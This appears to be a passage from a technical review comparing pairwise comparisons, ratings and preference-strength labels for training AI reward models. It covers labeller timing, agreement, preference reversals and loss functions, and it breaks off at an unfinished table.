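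Their experiment with photographs shows that even a ranking with lasting errors can be useful. They ranked 4,063 people by how old they looked, then used some people's real ages as the ratings. More judgments would not correct the ranking for people who look young for their age. With fewer than 500 real ages, adding the ranking still gave better predictions than the standard methods that used ages alone.

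Rare errors are harder to find. If labellers badly misjudge 1% of responses, 32 randomly chosen ratings will include none of those responses 72% of the time. Xing recommends being especially suspicious of near-even splits on questions that matter for safety, and these are good places to use verified ratings. Similar ratings for both responses would suggest that the gap is small, while very different ones would reveal something that labellers had overlooked. This works only if the check brings in something the labellers lacked, such as expertise, more time or a known answer, because a second labeller who reads just as quickly may miss the same mistake.

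## How fast, accurate and consistent human labellers are in each format

Searching with comparisons and verifying with ratings saves money only if comparisons cost less than ratings. In studies that timed both, one comparison usually took about as long as one unchecked rating. Comparisons tend to give a more accurate order, though not in every study. People's choices and ratings also sometimes contradict each other, which is a deeper problem for the analogy with auctions.

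### How long each answer takes

Xu and colleagues timed both formats on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Workers read descriptions of Airbnb listings in Seattle, with details such as the number of bedrooms and the review score. Some workers estimated a listing's nightly price, and others chose the more expensive of two listings. On average, an estimate took 63 seconds and a comparison took 64.

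Shah and colleagues seem to have found a much larger difference. They gave each of seven tasks to 100 people on the same website, and assigned each person at random to give numbers or make comparisons. These are the figures from their 2015 paper:

| Task | Time for comparisons | Time for ratings | Error in comparisons | Error in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 98 s | 181 s | 6% | 17% |
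| Ages from photographs | 31 s | 70 s | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 84 s | 144 s | 17% | 20% |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 316 s | 525 s | 40% | 42% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 66 s | 134 s | 20% | 29% |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 251 s | 342 s | 44% | 42% |
| Relevance of image search results | 105 s | 185 s | 31% | 35% |

But these times are for a whole task, not for one answer. The comparison version showed the same items in pairs, so if each item appeared in only one pair, people comparing items had half as many questions to answer as people giving numbers. They took 44% to 73% as long, so in that case each answer would have taken roughly the same time in either format, as it did with the AirBnB listings.

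Labellers spend much of their time reading the AI responses. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked four people to compare pairs of long responses to difficult questions. A plain comparison took 419 seconds. It took 455 seconds when people also highlighted the passages they liked or disliked, about five per response, and ticked reasons for each. Once a labeller has read both responses, further questions about them take little extra time. Willingness-to-pay questions likewise added only 6–10% in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. A labeller who rates one response has only half as much to read, so a rating could be quicker than a comparison.

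In *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025), five people who used a five-point scale took 52.8 seconds per example, 17% longer than the 45.2 seconds taken by five others who made simple choices between AI responses. With so few people in each group, the difference could easily come from the people rather than the format. The task was also side-by-side labelling, so the scale was probably closer to a rating of preference strength than to a score for a single response.

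Professional work takes far longer to judge. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on tasks from real occupations, experts averaged more than an hour per comparison.

### How many answers each format needs

Total labelling time depends on how many pairs each answer orders, as well as how long each answer takes. Ten price estimates take about as long as ten comparisons, but the estimates order all 45 pairs of listings, while the comparisons directly order only ten.

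In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts judged traditional Chinese paintings in both formats. Each expert scored 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique, then took a two-day break before comparing 612 pairs of those paintings on the same qualities. Across all 15 experts, the ratings took about 7 hours and the comparisons about 108. Experts averaged 34 seconds per painting and 42 seconds per pair, so nearly all the extra time came from the number of pairs.

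The comparisons took longer but gave a more reliable order. The ranking from one expert's comparisons had a correlation of 0.86 with the ranking from the whole panel's comparisons, while the corresponding figure for ratings was 0.79. But ratings were more reliable for the time spent. The average of three experts' ratings reached 0.91 and took about 1.4 hours in total, compared with more than 7 hours for one expert's comparisons.

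That calculation is a little unfair to comparisons. Each format is measured against its own five-person panel, and a group of three experts makes up more of a panel than one expert does. The experts also made more comparisons than they needed to. In a trial with an AI model in place of the experts, the ranking had mostly stopped improving well before 612 pairs. A method that chose its pairs carefully, like the sorting algorithms in the previous section, would save more comparisons.

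### Accuracy where the right answer is known

To compare accuracy, Shah and colleagues turned ratings into comparisons. If someone guessed that one person was 30 and the next was 40, this counted as a judgement that the second person was older. Ties counted as half an error. Direct comparisons were more accurate in all five tasks with known answers, by between 2 and 11 percentage points. The taglines and search results have no correct answers, so the table shows how often people disagreed instead. For taglines, people disagreed slightly less when they gave ratings. The size of the advantage for direct comparisons is uncertain, because the 2014 version of the paper gives the error for ratings of distance as 46% instead of 20%.

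Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two items by scoring each one in their heads. If they did, a direct comparison would be no more accurate than one worked out from two ratings.

The AirBnB experiment gave a similar result. Workers picked the wrong listing in 31.3% of comparisons, while the orderings implied by their price estimates were wrong 41.3% of the time. Neither format was very accurate, since guessing would be wrong half the time. Xu and colleagues then used these answers to predict prices. For the same total working time, Ranking-Regression, which uses both formats, predicted real prices much better than a similar method that used only estimates. Its advantage was smaller in predicting other workers' guesses. In their linear version, which describes a listing by ten features, using more than 50 comparisons brought little improvement.

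Comparisons also produced less disagreement, at 16.4% against 29.5% for orderings based on estimates. Part of that gap comes from how Xu and colleagues measured disagreement. They counted how many answers went against the majority, but only two people compared each pair, so when they disagreed, one of them still counted as the majority. If everyone goes against the usual view 21% of the time, this method gives about 16%, so fairer figures would be about 21% against 29.5%.

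### Agreement between labellers

Most judgements of AI responses have no known answer to check against, so researchers usually measure whether people agree. Comparisons often do better than ratings on this measure too. In a study by Zhao, Lin and colleagues, all five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs when they compared paintings directly, but on 28.7% when the comparisons were derived from their ratings.

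Ratings from different people are hard to compare because people use the same scale differently. One painting expert gave an average score of 2.30 and another gave 3.65. The share of scores that were 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81% from person to person. A developer can partly correct for this by subtracting each person's average and dividing by the spread of their scores, and in at least one study this was enough to put ratings ahead of pairwise comparisons.

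That study, *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018), had university students judge machine translations from German into English. Sixteen students rated 800 translations from 1 to 5, and 14 others compared the same translations in pairs. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when people agree completely and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

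| | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Between people, all answers | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| After correcting for each person's use of the scale | 0.28 | Not applicable |
| After also dropping inconsistent people | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| After dropping disputed items instead | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Same person, asked twice | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Ratings and comparisons were about equally reliable when all participants were included. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) cites figures of 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for comparisons as evidence that ratings are more reliable, but those figures cover only the 8 most consistent of 16 raters and the 5 most consistent of 14 comparers. Students were more consistent with themselves when comparing, though not statistically significantly so, and found comparing slightly easier. Kreutzer and colleagues report that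 comparisons were hardest when the two translations were similar, or similarly bad. A person who thinks both are bad can say so with ratings but not with a comparison.

Agreement on AI responses varies widely. Two people agreed on nearly 80% of comparisons in *TaP* (2025), where they could also call a tie, and experts agreed on 71% in *GDPval*. In CH-Wang and colleagues' study of long responses, agreement was 0.47 on Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance as alpha does. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports 0.39 on a similar statistic for HelpSteer2, where people read two responses and score each from 1 to 5. These figures come from different tasks and measures, so they don't show which format is better. In the study of fuzzy sets, people using a five-point scale agreed slightly more than those making simple choices.

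How similar the two responses are may matter more than the format. *Compare without Despair* (2024) measured how easy it was to tell two models' outputs apart. When the outputs were hard to distinguish, most sets of judgements were inconsistent, and inconsistency fell as the outputs became more distinct. This is a problem for a search that relies on comparisons, because the better the search works, the more alike the remaining candidates are likely to be.

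### Asking the same person again

When a labeller contradicts their own earlier answer, that is a clearer sign of error, or of having no settled preference, than when two labellers disagree, because their disagreement might reflect different tastes.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of AI responses after three days. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of cases. This rose to 74% when they had first called the response "much better" and fell to 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, but it suggests that strength ratings are useful even if the developer only wants to know which comparisons to trust. The painting experts repeated more of their judgements, between 78% and 93%, but they saw the repeated items within the same phase of the work.

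Ratings can be unstable too. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked at how people rated the harmfulness of requests on a scale from 0 to 100. When a person rated two requests with the same meaning but different wording, the scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. In a separate dataset, someone rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

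Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some of these scores express no preference. Few people have strong views about "Hi there! How can I help you today?", but the labeller has to enter a number. In other cases, labellers form a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind. One labeller gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

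Averaging won't necessarily remove such errors. The less consistent half of the people who judged harm gave scores 13 points lower on average, and excluding the least consistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. We don't yet know whether excluding them would produce a better reward model. Consistent people can also measure the wrong thing. For example, someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give steady answers, even if the developer meant "useful in practice".

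People's comparisons may also be weakly held. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had people choose between texts and then secretly swapped some of their choices. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps, so asking labellers to confirm their own answers is a poor check. This doesn't prove that the original choices were random, since a person can have a reason for choosing and then forget it.

### What checking a rating costs

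A second independent rating roughly doubles the cost of rating an item. At the painting experts' speeds, three ratings of one painting take about 100 seconds, as long as 2.4 comparisons. In the first section's invented example, a verified rating cost as much as five comparisons. That is plausible if the checker is a better-paid expert or has to look things up, but high if the checker is another labeller of the same kind.

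Adding raters can make a large difference. In the painting study, going from one rater to three raised the correlation with the whole panel from 0.79 to 0.91. However, the experts were giving opinions about art and were not checking each other's scores, so these figures are only a rough guide to what verification would add.

The developer also has to decide what counts as passing the check. All five experts gave a painting the same score only 5.7% of the time, and at least four agreed 23.1% of the time. Requiring exact agreement would therefore reject many reasonable ratings. Accepting scores within one point would keep more of them, but then a verified 4 might really be a 3 or a 5.

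Adding labellers doesn't remove an error they all share. Real AirBnB prices were $25 higher on average than the workers' estimates, and even the average of five estimates was often far from the real price. Looking up the real price would correct this.

### When people choose one option and price the other higher

Auction theory assumes that every question draws on the same valuation. If bidder 1 values A at 4 and B at 3, they will report those values when asked and choose A when comparing the two. Noise makes the answers less exact but doesn't change what they measure. Psychologists have known for decades that people don't always answer this way.

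In a classic 1971 study, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people often choose the safer of two gambles with similar average winnings but put a higher price on the riskier one. For example, one gamble might offer a 95% chance of winning $4 and the other a 30% chance of winning $13, which gives average winnings of $3.80 and $3.90. Ghafouri and colleagues cite this result, known as preference reversal, as a reason to doubt that labellers simply report preferences they already have.

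An auctioneer who received both answers could not fit any valuation to them, because the safer gamble ranks above the riskier one in the order query but below it in the value queries. Asking more questions of either kind would only confirm the conflict.

Economists were sceptical. In 1979, David Grether and Charles Plott tested whether careless answers or poor experimental design caused the effect, and they paid people according to their decisions. The reversals persisted. Random mistakes are also a poor explanation, because they should produce about as many reversals in the opposite direction, with people choosing the riskier gamble but pricing the safer one higher, and those reversals are much rarer.

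A leading explanation is that the form of the answer affects what people pay attention to. Because a price is an amount of money, people setting one start from the prize and don't adjust enough for the low chance of winning it. When choosing, they give more weight to the chance of winning. Some economists replied that the reversals might come from the procedure experimenters used to reward honest prices, which works only if people follow expected utility theory. Later experiments that avoided this problem still found reversals.

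This explanation suggests that a labeller's ratings and comparisons might conflict. When a rating form asks for accuracy on a numerical scale, labellers may count errors, but in a comparison they may choose the answer they would rather receive. Someone could then rate a dull but correct answer higher and still choose the livelier one.

### Seeing one option or two

Another kind of reversal depends on how many options people see at once. In one of the psychologist Christopher Hsee's experiments, people said what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more if it was the one that looked new, but people who saw both offered more for the larger one.

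Hsee's explanation is that some qualities are hard to judge alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. Seeing both dictionaries makes the number of entries meaningful. Both groups gave prices, so the answer format can't have caused this reversal.

A labeller who reads a single AI response will notice a spelling mistake but may not notice that the response leaves out an important side effect of a medicine. If a second response mentions the side effect, the omission becomes obvious.

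Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, found something similar with professional translators. The same three translators judged each translation in three ways: marking every error in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, and choosing the better of two. The first two methods scored each translation by the number and severity of its errors.

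| | Errors marked, one translation at a time | Errors marked, side by side | Choice between two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, a translator marked it consistently 27% of the time when seeing them separately and 68% of the time when seeing them side by side. Some of the improvement carried over to translations not seen together, perhaps because comparing had made the translator more alert to errors. Song and colleagues estimate that simple choices cost about a third less than marking errors.

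Agreement was highest when translators saw two translations and still scored each one. Some of the usual advantage of comparisons may therefore come from seeing both items. Developers can also show labellers both items when collecting ratings, as HelpSteer2 does.

Separate ratings may be a better guide than side-by-side judgements to whether users will be satisfied, because most people who use an AI system see one response at a time. Similarly, someone who buys a dictionary will usually own only one, and may notice its torn cover every day without ever counting the entries. For finding omissions, it helps to see both responses.

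### When ratings and comparisons of AI responses conflict

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested how often ratings and pairwise comparisons of AI responses conflict. People rated 1,000 responses from 1 to 7, and separately compared the same responses in 500 pairs, with ties allowed. Four people judged each item, and the results combine the answers of three of them. The two formats disagreed about 60% of the time, but most of these cases involved a tie.

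| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats favour the same response | 27.3% |
| Both formats give a tie | 13.3% |
| One format gives a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% |
| The formats favour opposite responses | 14.2% |

Ties are common with ratings because about 80% of the responses scored above 4, where only three whole-number scores are available. Direct conflicts between the formats are more serious, and occurred in 34% of the cases where both produced a winner.

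Even this doesn't prove that ratings and comparisons measure different things. Bansal and colleagues had 13 people give ratings and 13 others make comparisons, so the conflicts include ordinary disagreement between people. (Zhao, Lin and colleagues say the same people gave both sets of answers, but the appendix to *Peering Through Preferences* contradicts this.) If there is one correct order and each format finds it 78% of the time, with independent errors, the formats will conflict in 2 × 0.78 × 0.22 = 34% of cases, so noise alone could produce the observed rate.

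A further test by Bansal and colleagues makes the format look even less important. They collected new ratings from people who saw both responses together. These conflicted with the original ratings, for which people saw one response at a time, on 58% of pairs. Ratings and comparisons had conflicted at almost the same rate. The cause might be seeing two responses at once, as in Hsee's experiments, or it might again be noise. To tell which, the researchers would have needed to repeat the original ratings with new people and see how often the results changed.

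The conflicting pairs were also closer in quality, as the gap between the two ratings was largest, on average, when the formats agreed on a winner. In one conflict that Bansal and colleagues describe, the people who compared two responses liked the denser one and found the other dull, while the people who rated them marked the dense one down for not following the instructions. The paper's abstract describes the opposite tendency, in which raters scored dense responses higher and people making comparisons paid more attention to accuracy. This evidence is too mixed to say that either format favours density.

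The format can still change which AI system looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both from an AI labeller, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the chosen responses with those of a reference system, the comparison-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When people rated the responses instead, the gains were almost equal, at 4.3 points for the comparison-trained model and 5.0 for the rating-trained model.

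Differences between formats may matter less when developers judge whole systems. Song and colleagues found that, for individual sentences, side-by-side choices often conflicted with error scores given to single translations, but all three of their methods gave stable rankings of the translation systems.

### Deciding which format is right

If there is a single true order and two formats conflict, at least one answer must be wrong, but the conflict doesn't show which. The format on which people agree more isn't necessarily more accurate, because people can agree on a wrong answer. The AirBnB workers were wrong about real prices in 31.3% of comparisons but disagreed with the most common answer in only about 21%, so the most common answer must have been wrong for some pairs.

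Collecting more comparisons doesn't settle the matter either. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) scored texts on how much fear of immigration they expressed, using both an AI model's direct scores and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to human comparisons. Four new people then compared 60 of the pairs that the two methods had ordered differently, without knowing either method's result. Their agreement was only modest, which suggests that many of these pairs were hard to separate. Because they were also making comparisons, any bias from comparing would favour the Bradley–Terry scores.

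The pattern of conflicts between comparisons and ratings is more informative than their number. If errors are random, polished responses should do better in comparisons about as often as they do better in ratings. If they nearly always do better in comparisons, labellers are giving polish different weight in the two formats. This doesn't settle how much polish should count. Where there is no correct answer to check against, as with the tone of a reply to someone who is grieving, the developer has to decide whether to aim for a response people prefer when they see the alternatives or one they are glad to receive on its own.

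## Reward models trained on comparisons together with ratings

A developer can collect both comparisons and ratings, or ask labellers how strongly they prefer one response over another, and train on all of the data. Several groups have tried this, with mostly small gains, and very few of them compared methods at equal labelling cost.

### Training on willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum followed their theorem about the limits of comparisons with a public dataset, CardinalPrefs. Five labellers made more than 25,000 judgements on pairs of AI responses. For each pair, the labeller picked the better response and stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one, though no one actually paid. Labellers said they would pay 6.34 to get a proper list of data structures instead of a response containing only "#NAME?", but only 0.13 to get the more formal of two accurate explanations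 of the nuclear family.

These labels are preference-strength ratings, not ratings of single responses. The training loss is

loss = (r(preferred) − r(other) − w)²

where w is the stated amount, rescaled so that labellers who name large sums don't count for more. To save computing time, Whitfill and Slocum trained the language model directly, as direct preference optimization does, and used τ × log(new probability / old probability) in place of the reward. They compared this with ordinary direct preference optimization on the same pairs, in three experiments.

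In the first experiment, the two candidate models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could judge each model as a whole. Training on amounts favoured the model that labellers preferred overall in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on comparisons. The two methods chose different models in 48 cases. The reported percentages imply that labellers were indifferent in 12 of these and preferred the model chosen by training on amounts in 32 of the other 36. Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded one that looked promising, which may have made the result look stronger than it is.

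The second experiment replaced the labellers with an existing reward model. One training method received the exact difference between two responses' rewards, and the other received only which reward was higher. Training on exact amounts raised the average reward by about 50% more than training on comparisons, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than comparisons did after 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that amounts would be worth collecting even if a developer could afford only a tenth as many. But the simulated amounts contained no errors, whereas the human labellers agreed only about 67% of the time on a small set of shared pairs. The reward model that supplied the labels also graded the results. The experiment therefore suggests how much perfect amounts could help, but it doesn't measure the benefit of labellers' guesses.

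The third experiment used the human labels:

| Measure | Trained on comparisons | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs ranked correctly | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

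The pattern fits the theory, since training on amounts lost some accuracy on style but did better where more was at stake. But the evidence is weak. Both models ranked held-out pairs barely better than chance, and the results depended heavily on the strength of the penalty for straying from the earlier model. The models ranked 50% and 65% of pairs correctly with a weaker penalty, but both fell to 34%, worse than guessing, with a stronger one. The Arena-Hard difference is large as a ratio but amounts to 2.1 percentage points, and Whitfill and Slocum give no margin of error for it. Scores on tests of knowledge hardly differed.

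Reward models trained on amounts also predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error. This is expected, since they were trained on such amounts, but it shows that the amounts aren't pure noise.

### Loss functions for graded comparisons

Few datasets contain sums of money. Labellers more often choose from phrases such as "slightly better" and "much better", which developers can use in several ways. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three existing methods and proposes a new one, ordinal regression. In the table, Δ is the gap between the preferred response's reward and the other response's reward. The numbers are for a pair labelled "better", which is stronger than "slightly better". The numbers for willingness to pay and ordinal regression are invented.

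| Method | Loss for one pair | Gap that gives the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | −log σ(Δ) | None; a larger gap is always better |
| Margin | −log σ(Δ − 2) | None |
| Scaled | −2 × log σ(Δ) | None |
| Soft label | −0.85 × log σ(Δ) − 0.15 × log σ(−Δ) | 1.7 |
| Willingness to pay | (Δ − 2)² | 2 |
| Ordinal regression | −log [σ(3 − Δ) − σ(1 − Δ)] | 2 |

The first three losses push the two rewards apart without limit, and a stronger label only increases the push. The last three have a target gap, so they also penalize the reward model for making the gap too large.

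For the margin, scaled and soft-label methods, the developer has to pick numbers such as 2 and 0.85 by hand. Ordinal regression divides the possible reward gaps into intervals, one for each label, and learns the boundaries between them from the data, together with the rewards. If "better" covers gaps from 1 to 3, the model gives that label a probability of σ(1) − σ(−1) ≈ 0.46 at a gap of 2. At a gap of 5, the probability is only 0.10, because "much better" has become more likely.

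This creates a problem of scale. Once every pair falls in the right interval, doubling all the rewards and boundaries lowers the loss, and so does doubling them again. Afsharrad and colleagues therefore add a penalty on large boundaries. They also try a second loss that adds up a separate penalty for each boundary:

loss = sum over all boundaries b of −log σ(±(b − Δ))

The sign is plus if the gap should lie below the boundary and minus if it should lie above. A gap that lands two intervals away from the correct one is penalised more than a gap that lands in the next interval, because it is on the wrong side of more boundaries.

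*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (ICML 2025) gives a reason to record probabilities instead of winners. Suppose 60% of people would choose A over B. One person's choice, recorded as 1 for A or 0 for B, differs from 0.6 by 0.4 or 0.6, for an average squared error of 0.24. If a labeller can say "slightly better" and the developer records this as 0.6, that error disappears. The argument assumes the recorded numbers are right on average, which the paper justifies by the accuracy of crowds' average guesses. In its experiments, finer labels produced better reward models, and so did including some ties, which many developers discard.

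### Ratings and preferences on the same responses

Ratings are hard to compare with pairwise comparisons when each dataset has different prompts, so Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA (2024) collected both for the same responses in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Labellers first rated each of two responses on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then said which response was better and by how much, with three strengths in each direction and no ties, and wrote down why. The researchers aimed to have three to five people judge each pair.

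Because the labellers often disagreed, Wang and colleagues cleaned the data heavily. For each pair they averaged the three most similar answers, then dropped the pair if even those were far apart or if the average was close to zero. This left 7,118 pairs and raised agreement from 0.49 to 0.88 on a version of Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance. Much of that rise comes from removing the disputed cases.

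They then trained a 70-billion-parameter model in different ways and tested each version on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model has to give the better of two responses a higher score.

| Training labels | Loss | RewardBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | Squared error, (r − rating)² | 93.0 |
| Preferences | Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
| Preferences | Margin | 91.5 |
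| Preferences | Scaled | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then preferences | Squared error, then ordinary | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then preferences | Squared error, then margin | 93.0 |
| Ratings, then preferences | Squared error, then scaled | 93.7 |

Reward models trained on ratings and those trained on preferences did almost equally well, provided the loss made good use of the strength of the preference. Training on both with the scaled loss scored 0.7 points higher than training on ratings alone. With this many tasks, each score has a sampling error of roughly half a point, so that gain could be partly luck. Adding preferences with either of the other two losses didn't improve on ratings alone.

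The strength of a preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference between the two responses' helpfulness ratings. But when the ratings were equal, labellers still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of cases. Preferences therefore seem most useful for separating responses that get the same rating on a five-point scale.

Strength ratings mattered even less when Wang and colleagues skipped the reward model and trained the language model directly on the preferences. The ordinary, margin and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena-Hard, each with an uncertainty of nearly 3 points. This is a reason not to expect much from strength ratings in general, though it doesn't directly contradict Whitfill and Slocum, who used a squared-error loss and finer amounts.

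*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) trained many different models on the same data, HelpSteer2, and got a more lopsided result, with regression on ratings beating Bradley–Terry training on preferences by a large margin. This may be partly because its Bradley–Terry models learned only which response won. Wang and colleagues also found ordinary Bradley–Terry to be the weaker method, but closed most of the gap by using preference strengths. The preference data also leave out pairs that labellers couldn't separate, while regression can still learn from the ratings of both responses.

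### Whether ordinal regression does better

Afsharrad and colleagues tested their method on HelpSteer2 and its successor, HelpSteer3, with three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Averaging their results over the six combinations gives these scores, where RM-Bench is a second benchmark of the same general kind:

| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal regression | 78.5% | 63.8% |
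| Scaled | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Soft label | 73.8% | 59.9% |

These figures are for a symmetric version, in which "A is better" and "B is better" cover intervals of the same size. This version beat all three older methods in 7 of the 12 tests. It has an advantage on average, but not in every test. For example, on HelpSteer2 with one of the models, the soft-label method led by nearly 4 points on RewardBench.

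Ordinal regression looks more impressive when compared with ordinary Bradley–Terry. One model trained on HelpSteer2 made 433 errors on RewardBench with the Bradley–Terry loss and 282 with ordinal regression. When it was wrong, the average reward gap in favour of the worse response fell from 3.8 to 0.5. Some of the fall in that gap may only reflect the scale of the rewards. The penalty on large boundaries tends to keep all gaps small, and dividing the Bradley–Terry model's rewards by eight would shrink its average gap by as much without changing which responses it prefers.

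The method works well with labellers who use the scale differently. When Afsharrad and colleagues moved every label by one level, the boundaries could move too, so scores on RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. Replacing a quarter of the labels at random also did little harm.

Preference strength has to be used during training. Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted the boundaries between strength labels to reward models already trained with the older methods. On 448 held-out pairs, the best of these models predicted the exact strength label 16% of the time, compared with 30% for a model that learned rewards and boundaries together.

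### Training on both kinds of label at once

Ratings and comparisons need not cover the same responses. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, use a reward model with two output layers on top of one shared language model. The first layer gives an overall reward and learns from comparisons. The second predicts ratings for attributes such as correctness and verbosity. The loss is a sum:

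joint loss = average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the comparisons + average of (predicted rating − actual rating)² over the rated responses

A developer could therefore collect many comparisons and rate only a small share of the responses. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on a large set of comparisons together with ratings from HelpSteer2, and tested whether it was harder to exploit. For each of 1,000 prompts unlike those in the training data, each reward model they tested picked the best of up to 405 responses, and a larger reward model scored the picks in place of human raters. With one leading earlier method, the picks got worse as the number of responses grew, which suggests that the reward model was increasingly picking responses it had scored too highly by mistake. The jointly trained model did best.

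Training two separate models and averaging their scores worked badly in this test. The model trained on ratings was weak, for lack of data, and the average did worse than a model trained on comparisons alone. In the joint model, the overall reward on its own did about as well as an average of both layers. The ratings therefore seem to help mainly by improving the shared part of the model, and a developer may not need them to be accurate enough to use as scores. Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem in support. If the two kinds of label broadly agree, then

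average predicted rating ≥ c × overall reward − ε

for some constants c and ε. A high reward thus guarantees a minimum rating, but the guarantee means little if ε is large.

Fageot and colleagues need only one model output because they treat a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item, whose quality θ the model also learns. In the simplest case, a thumbs-up for A counts as a win for A over that item, with loss −log σ(r(A) − θ). Training adds this to the usual comparison loss, so ratings and comparisons both help to place A on the same scale.

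A developer can also use ratings to train one part of a reward model and comparisons to train another. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a model called ArmoRM, which first learns to predict ratings of several attributes by regression. Its developers then freeze that part and use comparisons, with a Bradley–Terry loss, to train a small layer that weights the predicted ratings and combines them into one reward.

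### Coarser scales and stricter agreement

If finer labels help, collapsing a rating scale should give worse results. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who rated AI responses for toxicity and four other qualities on a five-point scale. The researchers merged categories to make a three-point version, and also dropped the neutral answers to make a two-point version. They then trained seven language models on each version of the toxicity ratings and used an AI judge to score the models' responses.

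| Version of the 5,475 toxicity ratings | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Five points | −0.242 |
| Three points | −0.225 |
| Two points | −0.198 |
| Five points, majority rating only | −0.158 |
| Five points, only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

The five-point scale reduced toxicity 22% more than the two-point scale. Some of that difference may be because the two-point version lost the neutral answers.

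Ali and colleagues conclude from the last two rows that disagreement carries useful information. Another explanation is that strict filters leave much less data, since raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the responses. Either way, keeping only the ratings that several people agree on is a cheap form of verification, but it can discard most of the data a developer paid for.

Ratings can also be converted into comparisons. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 6,749 scientists rate AI-generated hypotheses based on the scientists' own papers. They paired hypotheses rated by the same scientist so that differences in how people use the scale would cancel out. Five ratings from one scientist yield up to ten pairs. They then trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the pairs, with a margin proportional to the difference between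 the ratings. In biology, the model predicted which of two hypotheses the scientist had rated higher 69% of the time for novelty, 67% for probability of being true and 62% for feasibility. The best existing reward model scored between 49% and 55%. Bao and colleagues report no results for a model trained without the margin, so the gain may come entirely from having expert labels. In early experiments by Wang and colleagues, however, pairs derived from HelpSteer2 ratings produced worse Bradley–Terry models than preferences that labellers had given directly.

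### What developers collect

Most large-scale training still relies mainly on plain comparisons, according to the survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026). Among the projects that have published details, Meta recorded preference strength at four levels for Llama 2, and NVIDIA collected ratings, preference strengths and written reasons for HelpSteer2. HelpSteer3 added written feedback and edits.

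The survey also used HelpSteer3 to measure how much information each kind of label adds. A labeller's choice of response provided most of the information needed to recover the group's overall preference, while scores and written comments added only a little. This supports using comparisons alone to learn how two responses rank. But because the survey measured information about a preference, the result provides little evidence about whether scores help in estimating the size of a gap across prompts or the quality of a single response.

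### Comparisons at equal cost

Extra labels help a developer with a fixed budget only if they improve the reward model more than spending the same money on plain comparisons would. Few of these studies can show that they do.

| Study | What it compared | Was the labelling cost equal? |
|---|---|---|
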